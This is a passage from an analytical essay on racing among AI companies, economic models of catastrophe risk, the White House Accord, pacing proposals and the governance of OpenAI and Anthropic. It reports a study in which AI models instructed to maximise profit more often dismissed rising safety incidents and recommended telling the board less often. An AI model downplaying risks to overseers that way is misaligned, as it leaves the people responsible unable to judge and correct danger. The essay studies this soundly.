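The 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Only the 69 months and the 6 per cent are the model's results. Gan describes the scenario as illustrative.

Gan didn't measure the importance of the contest, κ, either. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing on research. Impatience and the shared danger explained only a small part of that level of research, so Gan set κ to whatever value made up the difference. A reader who doubts the assumed level has no reason to accept the value of κ.

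How much of the risk is attributed to the contest also depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the companies have started counting all the danger from their own research closes only 39 per cent. The contest and the uncounted danger make each other worse, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

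Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for such a catastrophe. Gan reasonably expects the risk from a full-speed takeoff to be higher. But if that risk is below about 11.8 per cent, the companies would go faster than Gan assumed even with no prize for arriving first, because the danger would be too small to outweigh their impatience.

The case for waiting also assumes that safety knowledge grows with time. If it doesn't, a slower takeoff only prolongs the time spent living with dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Because Gan's result depends on this assumption, its direction is much more trustworthy than its size.

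### More rivals, shared findings and lone restraint

In Gan's model, extra companies make the race worse because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model that divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies, whereas Gan gives every new company its own computing. When more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety.

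They also find that above a critical number of companies, the companies keep racing even though each expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

Gan finds that if every company published its research findings immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without having to agree on one. They would slow because none could get ahead, and each company's research would make the frontier they all shared more dangerous. Existing open models fall well short of this because their developers release them late and keep some research private. Gan also assumes that computing capacity grows at the same rate whether or not companies publish, but investors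 might pay for much less of it if no company could gain a lead.

A company that slows down alone achieves far less than a common rule binding all three. If one company cuts its research to the level set by the rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve.

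Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. In their model, competitors should slow down when one company makes a believable commitment to caution, and all of them can end up better off. The disagreement is partly about the size of the cut. Gan also finds that rivals slow down when the cut is large, but that with a smaller prize they would respond to a small cut by speeding up. A company thinking of going first would need to know which response to expect from its rivals.

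### Whether danger slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, disagree with Gan more sharply. They find that enough danger can stop two profit-seeking companies from racing forever, even without a rule.

In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster is possible only if the more capable company advances beyond what safety research can handle, and it would end both companies' profits for good. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

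The outcome depends on how the danger of racing compares with two thresholds, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies can't sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. If g were 0.9, meaning that safety research moved at nine-tenths of top speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so better safety research can make restraint easier to sustain.

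In Gan's model, companies keep racing despite a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. But each company chooses one level of research for the whole period, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Real companies can also change speed, but they can respond only to what they see, and their rivals often have stronger AI models in-house than the ones they have released.

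Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and releasing it. A company that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival notices, and at intermediate levels of danger a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible. They suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, track progress inside the companies. Restraint can also fail if the models are already far ahead of safety research, because the leader would have to wait too long for the research to catch up.

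Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a larger shared disaster doesn't deter companies. A company that waits would still suffer a disaster caused by its rival, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision about when to move. Tan calls the conditions in which companies deploy AI at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

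The two papers differ mainly over what happens to the company that comes second. Tan assumes it gets almost nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh let both companies keep earning. The AI business looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model so far, since OpenAI's revenue kept growing after Anthropic overtook it. Tan's version would become more realistic if the first company to build a much more capable system could shut everyone else out.

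### An experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants race in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

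Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A player in the 60 per cent group who chose unsafe development half the time would face a 30 per cent risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that people's general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

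They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest result was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had just done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to take a risk, but the difference was statistically significant only if the analysis included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, those behind were estimated to be less likely to take a risk.

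The experiment can't show that competition made people reckless, because it had no comparison group developing without a rival. Participants also bore the risks they chose, whereas an AI company's decision can put strangers at risk, and people might be more or less careful with strangers' safety than with their own. The experiment still offers modest support for the idea that one company's shortcut encourages another's.

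### Sheltered companies

Racing between AI companies is hard to reconcile with premise 1. If large technology companies earn rents that are protected from competition, they should be able to spend a few more months on testing.

The economist Michael Keeley made a similar argument about American banks in 1990. When limits on competition kept bank charters valuable, banks had good reason to be careful, because a bank that failed would lose its charter. As competition increased, the charters lost value and banks took more risks.

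Gan's model gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be in AI. In the main scenario, each company keeps value equal to a third of the prize, whoever wins. If that secure value were as large as the prize, with κ unchanged, companies would use about 8 per cent of their computing for research instead of 50, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. If it were only a ninth of the prize, they would race as fast as they could.

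Keeley's argument works only for disasters that would cost the company its own income. Protection from competition gives an AI company little reason to prevent fraud against people who aren't its customers.

Critics can still reconcile premise 1 with racing if companies compete now because they expect the winner to collect rent later. Askell and her co-authors include customers' switching costs among the rewards for arriving first. In Gan's terms, lock-in would make an early lead more decisive. When κ is doubled, the three companies move at their maximum speed and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 per cent. Halving κ lowers that chance to 49 per cent.

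This makes racing depend on a forecast about rent, and there is little evidence for that forecast, since many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. But companies can act on the forecast even if it is false. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was talking of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. A large market doesn't guarantee large rents, but investors would probably pay less for the shares if they expected fierce competition to last forever.

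Google is a harder case, because it already has a very profitable search business and still races. It may not consider that income safe. If a rival's assistant could replace search, Google's existing rents are part of what the companies are competing for, which gives Google a reason to hurry. This explanation is close to Varoufakis's picture of lords fighting over peasants, but accepting it means giving up the stronger claim that rent protects its owner from competition.

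### Antitrust and common rules

The usual remedy for too much market power is more competition, which regulators can promote by blocking mergers, breaking up companies or helping new ones to enter. But in Gan's model, going from three companies to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent, while going down to two lowers it to 53 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues also find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 4 therefore faces a conflict, because the competition that would reduce rent may also speed up the race.

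Competition law exists to prevent agreements among rivals like one to slow down AI development, and such an agreement could protect the companies already leading. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics as different as Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could also protect the leading companies.

American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance under which authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. Gan also suggests treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. That distinction is sensible but won't always be clear, because a company that delays a better model also delays competition for its rivals' existing models.

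A limit set by law would avoid the need for a private agreement. Another option is to make winning less valuable through windfall clauses, under which the winner shares part of an enormous profit. Tan finds that a large enough share would remove the reason to deploy at an expected loss. This should appeal to critics of technofeudalism, because it targets the future rent directly and doesn't require fewer companies. However, companies would find it hard to make the promise believable before any of them has won.

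Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also see a case for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It would add a competitor, but a cautious one, and private companies might respond by becoming more careful.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

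Gan notes that the Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. Better audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If all three companies in the model raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, about the same as if one of them left the race. They would also spend more on capability research, which would undo part of the benefit.

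The audits might do more good in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where companies race partly because they can't see what their rivals are developing. But rivals would have to learn what the auditors found, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering turning the agreement into binding regulation. That would make the audits compulsory, but companies would still decide how fast to develop AI.

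### What the companies propose

Some of the companies have asked for limits that go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He also wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, which is most of premise 4. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support.

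In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed this with principles for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The evaluators would help with hidden progress, and the speed limit deals with what the Accord leaves out.

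OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. By December, Mowshowitz was reporting that OpenAI also wanted to pace frontier AI development.

It is fair to be suspicious when companies ask for rules that would bind their competitors. Karpf agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but objects to letting the head of the winning company decide how fast everyone should go. Companies may also ask for such rules out of concern for safety, because in the racing models a company that would like to slow down has good reason to want a rule that slows its rivals too.

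The details of a proposal to slow down would show how much the leading company is willing to give up. If every company has to slow down equally, the leader keeps its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's version of restraint, the leader holds back until its rival has caught up before the two advance together. A proposal from Anthropic that let OpenAI and Google catch up would be much harder to dismiss as a way of protecting its lead.

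## What it means for commercial incentives to dominate

Anthropic might call for slower AI development because it fears a disaster, because it is ahead, or both. Premise 4 holds that commercial incentives usually prevail when safety and revenue conflict. But "prevail" covers at least four situations, and a company can be guilty of one but not the others.

### Four senses of dominance

Commercial incentives dominate when a company chooses safety only if it loses no money by doing so. Suppose a developer can choose between two filters that block requests for help with poisons. The first costs nothing. The second catches twice as many requests but slows the chatbot enough to lose 0.1 per cent of customers. If revenue has priority, the company installs the first filter and never seriously considers the second. A single case of a company sacrificing revenue for safety disproves this claim about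 that company, and Anthropic's refusal of the US government's terms looks like one.

Commercial incentives dominate by weight when the company gives up some revenue for safety but counts outsiders' losses for much less than its own. Suppose it delays a release by two weeks, at a cost of $40 million, to prevent $500 million of expected harm to outsiders, but refuses to wait another month, which would cost $80 million and prevent a further $400 million. It paid 8 cents per dollar of harm prevented and refused to pay 20, so it values a dollar of other people's losses at between 8 and 20 cents. A company that bore all the harm itself would pay up to a dollar. The argument's conclusion requires dominance in this sense.

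Commercial incentives can dominate through the budget, when revenue determines how much time and money safety staff have. Suppose the sales department announces a launch in four weeks, but a dangerous flaw would take six weeks to find. The testers choose every test themselves, nobody overrules them, and they honestly report that they found nothing. Nobody chose money over safety, except perhaps whoever picked the date. Trout thinks that for many AI companies, falling behind is a more pressing threat to survival than rare liability claims, which would make such dates hard to move.

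Selection means that cautious companies lose market share, so the careless ones shape the technology whatever anyone intends. Suppose each group starts with half the market, and the cautious companies grow by 50 per cent a year while the careless ones double. After five years the careless companies have 81 per cent of the market, though nobody has changed their mind. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, makes a different complaint in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026), that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", which selection does not require.

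Critics and companies often talk past each other because they mean different things by "dominate". In October 2026 the critic Nathan Calvin published a list of Anthropic's failings, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these sacrifices were substantial. Amodei's list is good evidence against the claim that revenue has priority at Anthropic. To judge how much weight the company gives to safety, one would also need to know which sacrifices it considered and declined to make.

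### The counterfactual test

One way to find out whether money decided something is to ask whether the decision-makers would have chosen differently if they had the same beliefs about risk but no commercial stake (revenue, investment, share value and market position).

Suppose the head of a company believes that a new model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident and that two more months of tests would halve that chance, but she releases the model now. Commercial incentives decided the matter if she would have waited with nothing to gain from speed, but not if she would have released it anyway because she thinks people need it.

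One test is to ask whether a decision would have been different if the person making it had no financial stake. This works for claims that profit takes priority over safety or is given more weight. If the claim is that commercial pressure limits the time and money for safety testing, the test has to be applied to the person who set the launch date, because the testers might do the same work either way. Applied to one company, the test can't show whether the market favors careless companies, since a careless executive might be careless without a financial stake. Testing that claim requires asking which companies would lead if the whole industry had no such stake.

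A single decision rarely shows whether commercial incentives dominate at a company, because nobody can observe what the same company would have decided without the money. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company is money-driven, and that money-driven companies release early 90 per cent of the time and others 80 per cent. Seeing one early release raises the observer's estimate only to 53 per cent. Seeing the company turn down a $500 million contract on safety grounds would be far more informative. If 2 per cent of money-driven companies would do that, and 20 per cent of the others, the estimate would fall from 50 to 9 per cent.

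Even caution that costs a company money can be seen as commercially motivated. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. On that view, warnings about AI are a way to get rules that hurt competitors. An accusation like this could be made about any warning, so it is hard to refute but isn't worth much without other evidence.

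### A charity, a state and a monopolist

Suppose two companies have the same staff, models and beliefs, but investors own one and a charity owns the other. If both release the same model on the same day, the investors' wish for a return probably didn't set the date. But the charity still needs revenue to pay for computing, and it may want the profits even more than the investors do. If it can save a life for $5,000, a month's delay that costs $100 million means 20,000 fewer lives saved. Charity ownership therefore removes greed but leaves the commercial stake in place. A cleaner comparison would need a charity that had a large endowment and earned nothing from its models.

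A state laboratory with no customers has no commercial stake. If it cuts its tests from three months to one because it is racing a foreign laboratory, then rivalry alone is enough to make people hurry. But sales could still be harmful. A company might have two reasons to hurry, each sufficient by itself. Removing only one would change nothing, so someone who ran the counterfactual test on each reason separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. This is a more extreme form of the problem in Gan's model, where the contest's share of the risk depends on which cause Gan removes first.

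A monopolist has revenue but no rival, so competition can't explain any haste on its part. Gan's common rule approximates this case. Under it, the companies slow down a great deal, but only to protect their joint winnings. They don't count everyone else's losses in a catastrophe or what users would gain from getting AI sooner. A monopolist could therefore move too fast or too slowly for the public's good.

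### Other reasons to hurry

A leader who thinks a model is nearly harmless would release it even without a commercial reason. Few of the people who build AI seem to think that AI in general is nearly harmless. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. But the decision to release a model depends on what the leader believes about that model, and a leader can fear the systems of 2028 while thinking next month's model is fine.

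Others think delaying AI would lead to more deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a month's delay would mean half a million more deaths. But with eight billion people alive, that delay would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by more than 1 in 16,000. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger. Someone concerned mainly with helping the sick should also hurry medical uses more than coding tools, which bring in much of the money.

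Rivalry between states is a serious alternative explanation. The US government called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and Anthropic welcomed much of it while asking for strict export controls. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies based in China, which costs it revenue, so the concern is probably more than an excuse. Its support for export controls is weaker evidence, because they also hold back Chinese competitors. National rivalry doesn't explain very well why American companies race one another, since the United States would be no further ahead of China if Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places.

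Personal ambition would remain even if nobody developing AI owned shares. Some people want to be the one who built the first superhuman AI, and they would want it just as much if they worked in a university or a ministry. Heavy spending on feats that no customer pays for, such as proving famous theorems, may be a sign of this ambition, although such feats are also good advertising.

### Zarkesh's letter

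The remaining explanation is the belief that one's own company must lead for the world's sake. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this belief works. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team there, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter. He left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

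He thinks Anthropic selects for altruists and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, and he doesn't accuse his former colleagues of greed. In his view, the trouble starts with their altruism. If Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, there is an altruistic case for keeping it ahead, and safety compromises that help it stay ahead become easier to justify. He was disturbed by how hard it was for the company to make any decision that risked falling behind. By his account, Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

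The argument also depends on rivals being untrustworthy. Zarkesh worries that this gives Anthropic a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because a kinder view would make Anthropic's speed harder to defend. He believes this has sped up the race and reduced cooperation. He also thinks Anthropic has helped China through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If he is right, pushing the frontier partly defeats the aim of staying ahead of authoritarian states.

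He gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large training run. The letter is one person's account and doesn't describe any meeting where safety concerns were overruled, so it is more useful as an explanation of how good people might go wrong than as proof that they did.

Anthropic declined to comment, according to Business Insider, as cited in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei had already made the case for leading in his November essay. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it.

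EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports Zarkesh's objection that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them. This barely weakens Amodei's recruiting example, because a company that keeps losing good candidates has a reason to copy Anthropic whether it likes Anthropic or not. The objection is much stronger when the companies have to negotiate a common pace, since each will have to trust the others over ambiguous cases.

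### When a belief pays

Someone who believes Anthropic must lead would still push ahead even if they lost all their shares in it, so by the counterfactual test, commercial incentives do not dominate their decisions. But leading takes an enormous amount of computing, and the company needs revenue and investors to pay for it. An altruist who believes Anthropic must lead will therefore make many of the same choices as someone who only wants the money.

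The test has a deeper problem. It removes the commercial stake but keeps beliefs fixed, so it misses any influence the stake had on those beliefs. Zarkesh says he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. But the motive he describes is mostly not financial. People who think of themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work does harm, and charity staff would feel that too.

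*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) used AI models instead of managers to test whether an objective can change beliefs. Eight models each reviewed documents for an invented manufacturer, with and without an instruction that their main objective was to maximise profitability. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and an employee pointed out that they were still below the reporting threshold. With the instruction, the models dismissed the risk 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 60.5 per cent of cases instead of 74.4 per cent. They also rated the same facts as less serious.

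The subjects were AI models with no personal financial stake, so the results are only suggestive about people. Three of the eight models hardly reacted. In a follow-up, an instruction to pursue profit together with safety had nearly as large an effect as one to pursue profit alone (6.4 points compared with 8.3), though the 6.4-point effect narrowly missed statistical significance. An instruction about safety alone had almost no effect. The cause may be business language in general more than profit specifically.

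Timing helps a little in judging whether commercial incentives shaped a person's views. Amodei was working on AI's dangers by 2016, well before he had a company to protect, so his concern about risk didn't come from money. It's harder to tell whether his confidence in leading did. He calls it a lesson he has learned repeatedly, but if Zarkesh's history is right, the company became more willing to push the frontier as it had more to gain from doing so, which either learning or self-interest could explain.

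A better test is whether the belief changes when the evidence does. In November OpenAI published closely guarded figures on how fast its underlying models were improving, with no promise that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh sees this as a conciliatory gesture and thinks Amodei was too dismissive of it, but he allows that OpenAI may want a pacing rule based on those figures because the rule would benefit OpenAI. Some suspicion is reasonable, but if Anthropic's view of OpenAI stayed the same after several such gestures, including some that clearly gave up OpenAI's advantage, self-interest would become the better explanation.

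Another comparison is with people who have no financial stake. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, so he gained nothing from its valuation by warning about AI. But people who resign are the ones who disagreed, so their views don't represent those of everyone who stayed. Outside evaluators who see the same evidence as employees would be a fairer comparison.

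What a company does to end the race also matters. So8res (2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that anyone who tries to build superintelligence because others will build it anyway has an even greater duty to change those circumstances. In a report that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Anthropic said that slowing the technology would probably be good if it could be done effectively. That is close to admitting that competition makes the company go faster than it would like. But Amodei expects coordinated pacing to work without sacrificing commercial advantage, so by his own account Anthropic would give up little by supporting it.

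### A checklist for particular cases

1. What did the company give up? Compare the cost with its revenue, and look for the sacrifices it refused to make. A delay costs little if the company was short of computing anyway.
2. Who decided, and what did they stand to gain? Look for the person who set the deadline or the budget as well as the person who approved the release.
3. What did rivals do? Waiting is cheap when everyone waits. A company that held back while its competitors went ahead has given better evidence of caution.
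4. What else explains the decision? Consider each of the other reasons to hurry, and check whether informed people with no stake reached the same view of the risk.

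## Who owns and controls the AI companies

A company's owners can usually replace its directors, and the directors can replace its chief executive. If the owners want a return, an executive who delays too many models may lose the job. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures to prevent owners from exerting this pressure. If commercial incentives usually prevail even at these companies, the pressure must come from something other than shareholders' votes.

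### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI launched in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise much larger sums. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest backer.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so this was not a case of investors overruling a safety decision.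 But it showed that a board with the legal right to dismiss its chief executive could not sustain the dismissal once the staff were ready to leave.

OpenAI's effort to restructure began with that episode, according to KTLA. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped the idea after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Investors, however, were pressing OpenAI to restructure. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese company SoftBank, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to do so by the end of 2025.

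In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft.

The conversion also removed the cap on investors' profits. If an early investor's $10 million stake grew to $5 billion, the cap would have limited the investor to $1 billion and sent the other $4 billion to the nonprofit. Now the investor keeps all $5 billion. The foundation's own shares may well be worth more to it than the old arrangement if OpenAI does fairly well, but they are worth much less if OpenAI earns one of the largest fortunes in history. Critics of technofeudalism worry about that second outcome,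 and the cap was the only part of the structure designed for it.

### What the attorneys general required

The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the conversion in return for commitments that OpenAI signed on 27 October. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

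These terms are stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh safety against profit. If a month's delay for safety would cost shareholders $2 billion, OpenAI's directors are supposed to ignore that loss.

The rule has gaps, however. It applies only if somebody classifies a decision as a safety issue, and a plan to make ChatGPT more engaging could easily reach the board as a product question. Directors can also use the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, to justify considering money. A director who believes that OpenAI must lead for humanity's sake can argue that the company needs the $2 billion to fulfill its mission.

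The foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a new mission. The notice gives the state time to go to court but no automatic veto.

Most critics wanted more concessions from OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, was milder. It counted 20 concessions and judged the result much better than the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

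Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, points out that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. She told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two foundation directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are not members of the company's board. Kolter chairs the safety committee. Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

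### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. He wanted more than $180 billion in damages, both men removed and the conversion undone, according to Capital Brief. He also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021, and the limit was three years. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

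According to Fortune (2026), the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. The case is therefore weak evidence for either OpenAI or its critics. It does show that legal review can come late, since OpenAI had already converted, with the consent of two states, before a jury heard the complaint.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They made it a public benefit corporation and later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust owns one special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic says the trust exists for "key junctures" when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company.

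Critics doubted early on that the trust could do anything investors disliked. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, on terms Anthropic had not published. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the company's charter. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops, a pseudonymous writer, inferred that any such power had to be in the agreement.

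A more practical weakness was that a single resignation could end the trust's majority on the board. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The latter included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who broke ties under the charter, and his sister Daniela, the president. For about five months, then, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one. There is no sign that anyone planned this.

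The stock market listing changed the balance of control again. Anthropic issued one new share to a company owned by the seven founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Together the founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but hold just over half of the votes on most matters. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days.

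This protects Anthropic from impatient investors, but it leaves open how the public is protected from the founders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, which at the listing price of $83 would still leave each of them with about $4 billion. Employees might not restrain the founders, because they own shares too, and at OpenAI in 2023 the staff sided with the chief executive against the board.

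Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October were a global health leader, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Their main job is to choose directors and support them under pressure, which doesn't require expertise in machine learning. But directors who can't judge a model depend on what management tells them. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are a former White House official and the head of the drug company Novartis, who does come from an industry where long trials are normal.

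### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In its prospectus, the company warned buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned them that they would have almost no say, because holders of ordinary shares generally can't affect the outcome of a vote.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a company that has to balance their interests against a public purpose. Any such discount was hard to see in Anthropic's market value, which was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading, though the price has moved a lot since. Investors may have thought the public purpose harmless, or even good for business. They may also have thought it would never cost them much, in which case the price is a bad sign for anyone relying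 on that purpose.

Mowshowitz found a good deal of support in the prospectus for the second explanation. It mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that on the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build better AI.

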